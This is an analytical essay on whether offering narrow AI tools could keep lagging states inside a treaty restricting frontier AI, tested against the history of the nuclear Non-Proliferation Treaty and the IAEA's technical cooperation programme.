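# Technology-sharing bargains to keep lagging states inside AI restriction treaties

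## What the bargain is and what it would have to achieve

A technology-sharing bargain is a deal in which a state accepts limits on one technology and receives a related technology in return. The best-known case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, whose members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and may expect help with peaceful nuclear energy. Some AI governance researchers now propose a similar deal as part of a treaty against the most powerful AI. States that are behind in AI would give up their chance of catching up in exchange for AI tools that each outperform any human expert in a single field, such as weather forecasting or medical diagnosis.

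### What a restriction treaty forbids and permits

A restriction treaty is an agreement among states not to build AI beyond a stated limit. None exists yet. One of the fullest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets the main limit by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and subjects those between 10^22 and 10^24 to inspection. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 top-end AI chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored building. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would let developers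 build models as capable as the banned ones with a permitted amount of computing.

That line is strict. The full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the banned amount. Other proposals, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

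A leading state could draw its offer to lagging states from the AI technology that stays legal. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and it expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The treaty's technical body could also approve certain specialised training runs, for instance for medical purposes.

The treaty needs nearly every state to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They regard a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so on that view the treaty would fail if it failed to restrain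 even one state.

### Who the laggards are and why they might defect

A leader is a state at the front of AI development. A laggard is a state that is behind but might still catch up, or do harm by trying. Defection means staying outside the treaty, cheating while inside it, or withdrawing to build what it forbids. Laggards differ a good deal in what would tempt them to defect.

A close rival is the hardest lagging state to keep in a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of China's, which is close enough for the follower to imagine winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when such a state would rather race. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of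 catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's best choice depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and how uncertain the technology is.

If both sides fear catastrophe enough, both pause without any inducement. If each would pause provided the other did, they lack trust, which inspections can do more to build than gifts of technology can. A technology-sharing bargain is mainly meant for a third case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is comfortably ahead and afraid of catastrophe, but the laggard fears catastrophe less and treats the pause as a chance to gain ground. The bargain can work by reducing how much the loser of the race loses, and in the model a smaller advantage for the winner does make pausing rational over a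 wider range of conditions. However, better weather forecasts and faster drug discovery probably would not be enough on their own to reassure a great power that fears military subordination.

A close rival may also suspect that the treaty exists to keep it in second place. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

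A middle power with chips and talent starts further back, but a treaty makes it easier to catch up because the leaders have stopped advancing. Finke describes a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and so pulls roughly level with the leading members. Members would have little time to respond, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. Finke therefore recommends that they be able to withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of the newcomer. This means a middle power may break the treaty without building anything catastrophic, if the leaders believe it could and withdraw in response.

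Poor states with neither chips nor talent cannot do this. They would be more likely to defect by refusing to sign, or by hosting a foreign company's data centre beyond the inspectors' reach. Their reasons differ too. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe two motives relevant to such states: faster economic growth, and technological self-determination, meaning a say over a technology that a few rich countries and China now control. Shared tools serve growth quite directly but self-determination badly, so a poor state may want the tools and still resent the terms. Clare and colleagues warn that some sharing arrangements would create a dependence that the supplying states could exploit.

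The leader may be the reluctant one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats joining a treaty as a gamble in which the state that is ahead has more to give up. Even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race may gain by signing, on plausible assumptions about the risk of catastrophe and the value of victory. If the leader would not gain, the laggard might have to offer the concessions. This limits how much the leader can give away, since each tool it shares makes the treaty a slightly worse deal for it.

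### What the leader would offer

A superhuman narrow tool is an AI system that beats the best people in one field and is not meant to act outside it. One example would be a system that only predicts hurricane tracks but is more accurate five days ahead than any forecasting office. A coastal state would value it highly, and it is hard to see how a government could turn it into a general superintelligence. A narrow tool can still be dangerous, though. A system that designs new proteins can help make vaccines, but it might also help someone make a toxin.

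In this bargain, a laggard promises not to build the AI that the treaty forbids, and the leader supplies it with superhuman narrow tools for as long as it keeps the promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a general version of this trade, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of research. The narrow-tools bargain is more cautious than some other proposals, because the leader keeps its frontier research closed and shares only selected products of it. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues), by contrast, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

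Such a bargain also has to come early, because a lagging state can demand something in return for its restraint only while it could still race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of two rivals who do not yet know which will win. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both can gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no further incentive to share.

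### A test for the bargain

The offer has two effects, and they pull against each other. It may lower the number of states that defect, because members get something they want and stand to lose it. And the tools may raise a defector's chance of success, by training its engineers, speeding up its science or supplying a capability that it can redirect. To compare the two, write d0 for the share of laggards that would defect if the leader offered nothing, and s0 for the average chance that a defector succeeds in building what the treaty forbids. Let d1 and s1 be the same quantities with the offer in place. The product of the two is the chance that a laggard picked at random both defects and succeeds, so sharing lowers the risk from defectors only if

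d1 × s1 < d0 × s0

An offer that succeeds diplomatically can still increase the risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without the offer, 30% of laggards would defect, each with a 10% chance of success. The risk per laggard is then 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030. Now suppose that the offer halves defection to 15%, but the shared tools raise a defector's chance of success to 25%. The risk becomes 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, which is a quarter higher. Halving defection reduces the risk only if a defector's chance of success less than doubles, and here it is multiplied by 2.5.

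If one success is enough for disaster, the chance that at least one laggard succeeds is the more natural measure. With 20 laggards acting independently, the same invented figures give a chance of about 46% without sharing and 53% with it, so sharing again raises the risk.

The states that an offer wins over may well be the ones that had little chance of succeeding anyway, which the averages hide. Take the 20 laggards again (the numbers are still invented) and suppose that six would defect without the offer: a close rival with a 50% chance of success and five weak states with 2% each. Their average is 10%, as before. The offer persuades three of the weak states to stay in, so defection falls by half. But the average chance among the remaining three is now 18%, even before the tools have helped anybody, so the product of the defection rate and the average chance falls only from 0.030 to 0.027.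 If the tools then raise each remaining defector's chance by more than about a ninth, the whole gain disappears, and a count of signatures would not show it.

The values of d and s are also not independent. A state that expects the tools to bring the forbidden system within its reach has more reason to sign, collect them and cheat. Roussel and colleagues' model is consistent with this, since the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, and a tool that narrows the gap moves them towards that position. A state that never signs can get the tools only through theft or resale, while one that cheats from inside the treaty, or leaves after some years, has had their full benefit. So s1 depends heavily on how states defect and on whether the leader can take the tools back.

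Both effects shrink if laggards can get similar tools elsewhere. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times. If a leader offers tools that laggards can already get for free, it gives them little reason to accept restrictions, though it also adds little danger.

The test so far ignores states that keep the treaty and still do harm with what they receive, for example by using a shared tool for surveillance or weapons research. This needs a separate term. Let m be the added chance that a state inside the treaty misuses a tool seriously, and let h be the size of that harm relative to a successful defection. The condition becomes

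d1 × s1 + (1 − d1) × m × h < d0 × s0

A version of the bargain with d1 and s1 both at 0.15 passes the first test, because their product, 0.0225, is below 0.030. But if one member in ten misuses its tools, and each case does a tenth as much harm as a successful defection, misuse adds 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0085. That brings the total to 0.031, and the bargain fails. The added term grows with the number of members, so misuse matters more when the offer recruits more states. The test covers only the claim that sharing makes a restriction treaty safer. It leaves out the tools' benefits, which might justify sharing them even if doing so reduced security somewhat.

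### Why the nuclear treaty is the usual model

Nobody has measured d or s for AI, and most of the discussion starts with the nuclear record as the obvious comparison. Hatz found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works usually justify the comparison by the dual-use character of both technologies (each has peaceful and harmful uses) and by the scale of the possible harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the NPT and its inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, as one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI. The NPT's appeal as a model for the bargain is clear from Scher's summary in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), which describes it as an arrangement that keeps nuclear weapons from most of the world and allows nuclear power as "compensation".

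The comparison with nuclear technology is imperfect in some respects. Hatz lists the standard objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop most of it, software is hard to monitor, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Scher adds that making an AI system more powerful more or less makes it more dangerous, whereas people can tell a power station from a bomb. If so, leading states will struggle even more to identify AI tools that are both valuable and harmless than nuclear suppliers did to identify peaceful equipment.

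Still, the NPT has run for more than half a century with nearly every state as a member, and there is evidence on both sides of the inequality. Scher and colleagues observe that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after having been a member. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) cites critics who contend that sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built, in which case the offer raised the risk it was meant to lower.

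## How the nuclear treaty trades peaceful technology for restraint

Governments began sharing peaceful nuclear technology well before anyone had to promise restraint in return. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each donate fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, to a new international agency. Other countries could draw on the stockpile for research and power. Davenport (2022) notes in *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, that the speech did not mention inspections. Eisenhower intended the plan to serve arms control by keeping the Soviet Union from using the donated material in bombs.

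The United States dropped the stockpile during the negotiations that created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the prospect of sharing had already made negotiators worry that states would divert civilian material to weapons. So besides promoting nuclear technology, the agency would apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for such diversion. The agency's Statute came into force in 1957, but the agency did not hire its first inspector until 1959 or carry out its first inspection until 1962.

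*International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the history of these agreements, argues that the planners of Atoms for Peace were thinking about a Soviet arsenal large enough to destroy America's cities and paid little attention to small states with a few bombs. In its account, they therefore spread dual-use technology around the world and sped up the proliferation that later governments had to deal with.

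The Statute also does not require members to forgo nuclear weapons. Any IAEA member may apply for the agency's assistance, and the NPT did not change this.

### What states without nuclear weapons demanded

The first proposals for a treaty offered states nothing in exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, who brought the idea to the UN in 1958, argued that the spread of these weapons endangered countries without them as much as countries with them. He thought states should renounce them for their own safety and saw no reason to reward them for it. *International Nuclear Controls* traces the shift towards a bargain to a Swedish resolution of 1961, which asked on what conditions states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. The question implied that a state might reasonably acquire them if its conditions were not met. Of the 62 governments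 that answered, most wanted their neighbours to make the same promise, and several wanted the superpowers to halt their build-up.

Demands for technology became prominent in the final negotiations, between 1965 and 1968. India claimed a right to "unrestricted" nuclear development, including the right to produce fissile material without intrusive inspection and to set off nuclear explosions for research. Brazil's representative wanted nuclear energy in every form, explosives included, to speed up the country's development. Both governments were keeping open the option of a bomb, and their arguments may have served partly as a cover for that. But Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear power programmes, were just as insistent. They objected to a treaty that would leave them permanently inferior in a whole field of knowledge. Nigeria even asked that its scientists have the chance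 to study the technology of nuclear explosives.

Germany and Japan worried instead that inspectors from the nuclear powers would steal their industrial secrets. Both were developing fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. The German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, proposed that inspectors check only the end points of the process, perhaps with automatic instruments.

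Technology was one of several things states wanted in return for restraint. Brazil also wanted a guarantee that nuclear powers would not attack or threaten states that had given up nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted the superpowers to state in the treaty what they would do about their own arsenals, and Italy wanted a time limit on the promise of restraint. The final text has provisions on most of these points, including a commitment to negotiate disarmament in good faith (Article VI) and a right to withdraw at three months' notice (Article X). It is therefore hard to say how much restraint the technology secured by itself, and an AI restriction treaty that copied only the technology clauses would leave out the other parts of the bargain.

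### What Articles III, IV and V promise

Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These states accepted this restraint but also won several concessions on how inspections work. Safeguards must "avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of members. The preamble directs inspectors towards the flow of material at certain strategic points, which limits their movement through a plant. Germany and its neighbours could meet their obligations through equivalent procedures run by Euratom, the European nuclear agency.

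Article IV contains the treaty's promise of technology. It affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that a state uses the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which ban transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons. All members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, call this a positive obligation to share, but it is weak because the article names no supplier, quantity or date. Spain and Mexico proposed adding a duty on the nuclear powers to give aid. According to *International Nuclear Controls*, an overwhelming majority of UN members rejected their proposals, along with wording that would have covered "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". A member that is refused a reactor by one supplier can complain that the supplier is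 not facilitating exchange, but nothing in the treaty entitles it to the reactor.

The negotiators never settled which technologies count as peaceful. The Dutch representative argued that if a state had accepted safeguards, suppliers should assume their help would not go into weapons until someone clearly established otherwise. American officials at times also drew a sharp distinction between civilian and military technology, arguing that a controlled reaction has nothing to do with an explosion. The opposing view is that some civilian plants come too close to bomb-making for inspection to help. Enrichment, which concentrates the useful form of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can both yield bomb material. At plants that handle such material in bulk, inspectors may be unable to account for all of it, and a state could divert enough for a weapon before they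 noticed.

The US State Department's planners took the second danger seriously. In an internal paper of May 1968, "After NPT, What?", they predicted that many states would use the treaty's terms to build plutonium separation plants and breeder reactors, and that a number of these states would be able to explode a bomb within a year of withdrawing. They therefore expected peaceful exchange to raise a defector's chance of success (s1 in the test set out earlier). The US government went ahead with the treaty anyway, evidently because it thought that the treaty would reduce the number of defectors by enough to make up for this, or that states would acquire the technology regardless.

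Article V deals with nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals and harbours. An explosive device for moving earth is also a bomb, and no inspector could tell the two apart by examining them. The treaty therefore barred states without nuclear weapons from building or receiving the explosives, but promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, at a price that excluded research and development costs. In practice, a nuclear power would have kept custody of the device and set it off for the customer. A leading state could apply the same principle to AI by running a tool on its own computers and sending back only the answers.

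Countries gained little from Article V. The United States, the Soviet Union and India experimented with peaceful nuclear explosions but eventually gave them up, and hardly any government now expects an economic benefit from them. But the United States had promoted them since the early 1960s, partly as an argument against a complete ban on nuclear testing, and this gave India and Brazil a respectable reason to demand nuclear explosives of their own. *International Nuclear Controls* records that Brazil and Argentina initially refused to join the NPT because it would not let them have such devices. When a leading state exaggerates the civilian value of a technology it means to withhold, other states demand more in return for restraint.

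### Whether it was ever a trade

Some scholars deny that the NPT was an exchange of technology for restraint. In a 2014 article discussed in *The IAEA Solution*, Swango argues that in 1968 the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons. It was also willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty, so access to the technology did not always depend on joining.

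Stafford and Trager reply that the superpowers added guarantees on peaceful nuclear energy after other governments objected to the treaty. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone who lacked them, and their talks until then had dealt only with stopping the spread. Other governments opposed a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers could not ignore these objections, because they came partly from countries that a 1958 US intelligence estimate had judged capable of building a bomb within ten years. Washington and Moscow began revising the text in the second half of 1967 and added the guarantees before the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Swango's article itself reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join a discriminatory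 system without getting something in return.

Both accounts can be right, because Swango mainly describes what the United States intended, while Stafford and Trager mainly describe what other states required. The promise of technology helped win agreement to the treaty, but it did not create a bargain in which each side could withhold its part if the other failed to deliver. The AI proposals need such a bargain if access to tools is to discourage cheating.

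American officials have since tended to describe the relationship differently. Ford (2018), then an Assistant Secretary of State, said in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech to an IAEA conference, that suppliers can share nuclear technology only because the non-proliferation rules give them confidence that it will not spread dangerous capabilities. On this account, restraint makes sharing safe, so recipients have their own reason to protect the rules. The argument has some merit, but it also suits suppliers because it implies that they owe nobody compensation.

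### How India's test changed the terms

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not broken the NPT because it was not a party to it. That was part of the problem for suppliers, since a country could receive civilian technology, stay outside the treaty and use what it had learned to make a bomb.

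The main suppliers responded by agreeing on export rules among themselves. According to Davenport, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that the IAEA could not control the spread of dual-use technology by itself, and they cooperated to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Gibbons found in a 2020 study, on which Stafford and Trager rely, that most major suppliers also began to require customers to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. States outside the treaty now risked losing access to the technology, which gave them a reason to join that the 1968 text had lacked. The suppliers did this without amending Article IV.

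The IAEA tightened its own aid as well. In 1977 it stopped assisting with the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and handle it afterwards. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, suggests something looser than a ban. It says that the IAEA applies safeguards to any aid it provides in four sensitive areas, which would make little sense if such aid were banned. The areas are uranium enrichment, reprocessing, the production of heavy water (which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium), and the handling of plutonium and fuels containing it.

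The list also has gaps. Experts at the US Energy Department told GAO that the technology of ordinary power reactors, which falls outside the four areas, might help a state design a reactor for making plutonium. Even routine skills such as handling radioactive material could be somewhat useful in a weapons programme. A list of forbidden items can stop a supplier from handing over an enrichment plant, but it does much less to control what engineers learn on legitimate projects.

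To the recipients, the new conditions seemed to change the deal after they had signed it. As early as the 1950s, developing countries had suspected that inspections were a way for the great powers to keep the benefits of nuclear technology to themselves. Davenport finds much the same argument today among states that refuse the Additional Protocol. This voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement, drawn up in 1997, gives inspectors access to more sites and information.

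### How a technical cooperation project works

The IAEA delivers its part of the bargain through its technical cooperation (TC) programme, which gives member states equipment, training and expert advice. For example, the programme helped Albania install a radiotherapy machine at its only public cancer centre and train the staff. The programme normally approves new projects every two years, and an application takes a little over a year.

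The government submits a short concept in September of the year before approval. IAEA officials screen the concepts over the autumn, and the government writes a full proposal by the following March. According to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?*, the proposal must include a work plan and timetable, the money or help requested, evidence that the project fits a national programme, and an explanation of why a nuclear technique is the best way to reach the goal. The applicant must also show that it has the necessary safety and security arrangements. Agency staff return the proposal with comments, sometimes several times. They prefer projects with strong government backing and a good chance of working.

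Since 2004 the agency's Safeguards Department has also reviewed proposals for proliferation risk. By July the secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, decides which projects it will support. Member states discuss them at the General Conference in September. In November the list goes to a committee of the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that runs the agency between conferences, and then to the full Board for final approval. This single approval covers each project for its full duration, which averages three to four years.

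During delivery, a project officer in Vienna works with a technical specialist and a liaison officer in the recipient country. The agency buys the machine, sends experts to help install it and may place local staff on fellowships abroad, of which it grants about 1,600 a year. The Safeguards Department checks purchase requests as they come in. Under the standard agreement, the recipient promises to use the help peacefully, and the IAEA transfers ownership of the equipment. Oversight largely ends when the project does. GAO found that the IAEA did not systematically check whether completed projects were still running or whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work.

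### What the programme costs and where the money goes

The sums are small by the standards of nuclear energy. In 2010 the programme cost $114 million, of which less than 6% went to the fuel cycle. Getmansky calculates that $68 million was spent on national projects in 119 countries that year. That figure is adjusted for inflation and excludes regional projects. Between 2004 and 2012 the mean allocation was about $403,000 per country per year.

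Recent figures are of similar size. The programme proposed for 2026–27 has 452 projects, according to a summary by AllMind AI. By the end of October 2025 the main fund had received €70.6 million, 72.1% of its target, so the target was about €98 million. The IAEA's financial report for 2024 shows that transfers to the partners that receive its aid rose by €3.8 million, or 4%, which implies a total just under €100 million. In 2007 the fund's target was $80 million for some 145 member states. The IAEA now has 180 members, so the fund has grown little per member and has probably shrunk after inflation.

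Most of the work has no obvious connection with weapons, and GAO counted 18 technical areas that the programme funds. Projects use radiation to sterilise insect pests, breed hardier crops, trace groundwater and treat cancer. Ford credits the programme with helping Panama raise its rice yield by half and Senegal eradicate the tsetse fly, though these claims come from a speech for a donor, which has reason to praise the programme. Help with the fuel cycle continues, but it is less common. In Getmansky's data, 13% of the yearly observations of member states include at least one project on the fuel cycle or nuclear engineering, compared with 28% for agriculture and health.

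An average of $400,000 a year cannot have persuaded a country that could realistically build a bomb to forgo one. For such a country, the valuable part of Article IV is the trade in reactors, fuel and training with supplier states, which mostly takes place outside the TC programme. The programme matters more to poorer members, which benefit from projects such as a cancer centre or a pest-control scheme. Getmansky reports that developing countries regard it as development aid, while richer members regard it as payment to developing countries for accepting safeguards.

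Members' contributions are also voluntary. The agency sets a target for each member, including a quarter of the fund for the United States, but cannot compel anyone to pay. In 2007, 62 members paid less than their share, and 47 of those paid nothing. The overall shortfall was only 4% because the large donors did pay. The benefit therefore depends on a few governments deciding each year to keep funding it. Ford says that from 2011 to 2017 the United States alone gave nearly a third of the extra contributions made on top of the main fund.

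### How well the agency screens projects

The IAEA's Safeguards Department, which looks for diversion, did not start reviewing the programme's projects for that risk until 47 years after the Statute came into force. Outsiders cannot judge how well its reviews work, because the IAEA keeps the results secret. It would not even tell the American auditors how many proposals the department had flagged.

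The United States does its own check, which GAO was able to examine. From 1998 to 2006, Energy Department officials and scientists at the national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals. For 1,519 of them, or 97%, they had only the title. The rest came with more information but often lacked crucial details such as equipment specifications. Reviewers had so little to work with because a country and the secretariat keep a proposal confidential while they draft it, and other members have no formal way to see it. Information tended to arrive shortly before the Board's vote, when changes were hardest to make.

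In 2006 Iran applied for help under the misleading title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran said the heavy water reactor, near the town of Arak, would make medical isotopes, but it could also have produced plutonium for weapons. The secretariat approved the application, and the Board turned it down only after the United States and other members objected.

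The reviewers raised possible concerns about 43 of the 1,565 proposals, in some cases only because they needed more information. The IAEA approved at least 34 of the 43. The State Department was supposed to follow up on the concerns but could document its follow-up in only one case, the Arak reactor. A reorganisation in 2005 had cut its staff for this work from 14 to 5.

These numbers show how little the largest donor knew about the projects it was paying for, not that the projects were dangerous. The secretariat's staff saw the full proposals, and a flagged project on materials testing may have been innocent. The State Department told GAO that no TC project in the countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme. GAO fairly replied that nobody working mainly from project titles could be completely confident of this. Statistical studies have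 since tested whether such aid makes weapons programmes more likely, and their results are best considered with the wider evidence on nuclear assistance.

The agency also did little to make its aid conditional on a state's behaviour. Between 1997 and 2007 it gave $24.6 million to India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT. In 2007, 13 NPT members that had missed the treaty's deadline for a full safeguards agreement were still receiving help. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it, and other officials said that the Statute gave the secretariat no power to discriminate. The Board ruled in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but Iran's projects were not restricted until 17 months later, after the UN Security Council had passed a resolution.

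This left a way around the suppliers' conditions. Three TC projects supported Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In 2007 the State Department concluded that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly. The United States was helping to fund, through an international body, a kind of transfer it would not have licensed itself. An AI bargain that involved both an international agency and individual suppliers could have the same gap unless both applied the same conditions.

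### Who gets the aid

The IAEA says it judges requests for aid on technical merit. Getmansky tested this with data on 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, looking at which states received aid each year and how much. She scored each state from 0 to 1 by how far its votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States. Need explains part of the pattern, since countries with smaller economies were more likely to get help with health and agriculture. But politics also mattered, most of all for states whose votes were far from American positions.

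For those states, holding a seat on the Board of Governors and bringing the Additional Protocol into force each raised the chance of receiving aid by about ten percentage points. Some also received more money. A country about as far from the United States as South Africa, with one of the Board seats designated for states with advanced nuclear technology, received an estimated 77% more than a similar country without one, though the margin of error runs from 21% to 159%. Getmansky interprets this as influential members using aid to win cooperation from governments that would otherwise be unlikely to give it.

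The data do not record who applied and who was refused, so they cannot rule out that governments with a seat on the Board simply become better at applying. Many allies of the United States are also too rich to want the aid, and the result for Board seats is statistically weaker than the one for the Additional Protocol. However, neither a Board seat nor closeness to the United States predicted who received help with the fuel cycle, so there is no sign in these figures that political influence helped states obtain the more sensitive technology.

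The finding on the Additional Protocol comes closest to an actual exchange of technology for restraint. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year in aid on average before 2009, when it signed the protocol and its aid rose to $455,700. Neighbouring Qatar did not join, and its aid did not rise comparably. The Emirates were also starting a nuclear power programme at about that time, which would have given them more to ask for, so the protocol may not explain the whole increase. Still, the wider pattern suggests that aid can reward states for accepting tougher inspections, even though no IAEA rule makes aid conditional on accepting them.

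## Whether the offer of nuclear technology brought states in and kept them in

IAEA aid was too small to persuade a capable state to give up the bomb, but reactors and fuel might have been enough. In *Supply to Deny*, the article Stafford and Trager rely on, Gibbons (2019) argues that the conditions suppliers attached to their help after India's 1974 test persuaded states to join the NPT. She thinks statistical studies linking nuclear assistance to weapons programmes have overshadowed this effect. Joining also makes it harder for a state to build a bomb later.

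Gibbons bases the argument on case studies of how governments made their decisions. She counts Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among the states that joined partly to receive Western technology. "Partly" could mean that technology was a major reason or a minor one, and the records differ a good deal between countries.

### Italy, Japan and South Korea after India's test

The best archival evidence comes from *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), a study of declassified American and other documents. Before 1974 the United States barely tried to get other states to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon ruled out "arm twisting" in 1969, and in January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might take its time and so keep potential enemies worried. India's 1974 nuclear test changed American policy, and changed Canadian policy even more because Canada had supplied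 India's reactor.

Italy had signed the treaty but not ratified it. After the test, senior officials in its foreign ministry looked for ways to delay or avoid ratification, and a collection of essays included a call for an Italian bomb. American officials hinted that a state outside the treaty would find it harder to get nuclear fuel and credit for new power stations. Canada said outright in March 1975 that it would seriously consider selling Italy uranium only after Italy had ratified. The Italian Senate approved the treaty the following month. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that Italy's suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification. One of the treaty's main opponents in the ministry became ambassador to Washington that summer and made a point of checking that enriched uranium would keep coming. This suggests the concern about supply was real, though Moro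 may also have found it convenient to blame foreigners for an unpopular decision.

In Japan, the United States first had to undo the harm its own policy had done to the case for ratification. Opponents of the treaty could argue that Washington did not really want Japan to ratify, and that American plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was a member, proved Japan did not need the treaty to get fuel. The second argument weakened when the United States demanded inspection of every nuclear facility in both countries and the sales stalled. Japanese industry became convinced that future supplies depended on ratification, and a government representative told parliament that staying out would harm the country's nuclear power programme. Japan ratified in June 1976.

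In late 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, approved a plan to build a nuclear weapons capability within a decade. In January 1975 Canada told his government that it would sell South Korea a power reactor only if the country ratified the NPT. A Canadian diplomat learned on 26 February that Park had decided to ratify, and South Korea did so in April. Many scholars credit the US Congress for the ratification, but the resolution they point to, which would have held up a reactor loan, was not introduced by a senator until 7 March.

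South Korea's weapons programme continued for some twenty months after ratification, until American threats and a lack of technical progress ended it in December 1976. The reactor sale secured Park's signature but did not stop him from pursuing weapons, so counting members would have made the bargain look successful while South Korea was cheating. In the test set out earlier, South Korea still belongs among the defectors (d1).

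These cases also help to explain why Fuhrmann found in 2009 that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to receive peaceful nuclear technology, and by one measure less likely. If technology were the reward for joining, one would expect members to be more likely to receive it. O'Mahoney suggests that the states most afraid of losing their supplies ratified before anyone cut them off. The threats worked without being carried out, so they left little trace in data on which states received technology.

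### Indonesia, Egypt and the choice of cases

The offer of technology can explain less in Indonesia. After Suharto took power in 1967, Indonesia halted any efforts towards a military programme and agreed to put its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. It signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1979. The prospect of a reactor may have sped up ratification, but Indonesia had given up on the bomb before suppliers tightened their conditions.

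Egypt also joined, but Gregory describes how its officials then accused suppliers of breaching Article IV by restricting technology, a charge their foreign minister pressed at the treaty's 1985 review conference. Egypt has also refused the Additional Protocol, which requires more intrusive inspections. Gibbons (2021) notes in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Egypt has still arranged Russian and Chinese help with its planned reactor at El Dabaa. So technology may have helped bring Egypt into the basic treaty, but suppliers could not use it to obtain stricter inspections once other suppliers were willing to sell without them.

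Gibbons extended her argument in a book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), which credits American diplomacy in general and treats nuclear assistance as one of several instruments. Shaw (2022) explains in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, a review of the book, that Gibbons chose Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba because they differ in how closely they are tied to the US-led international order. Gibbons expects close partners to join after little more than a diplomatic request, looser partners to need material rewards or personal appeals from the president, and adversaries to face coercion, which often fails. Cuba, the adversary among the four, appears to have joined because it feared an American attack after an official accused it in 2002 of having a biological weapons programme.

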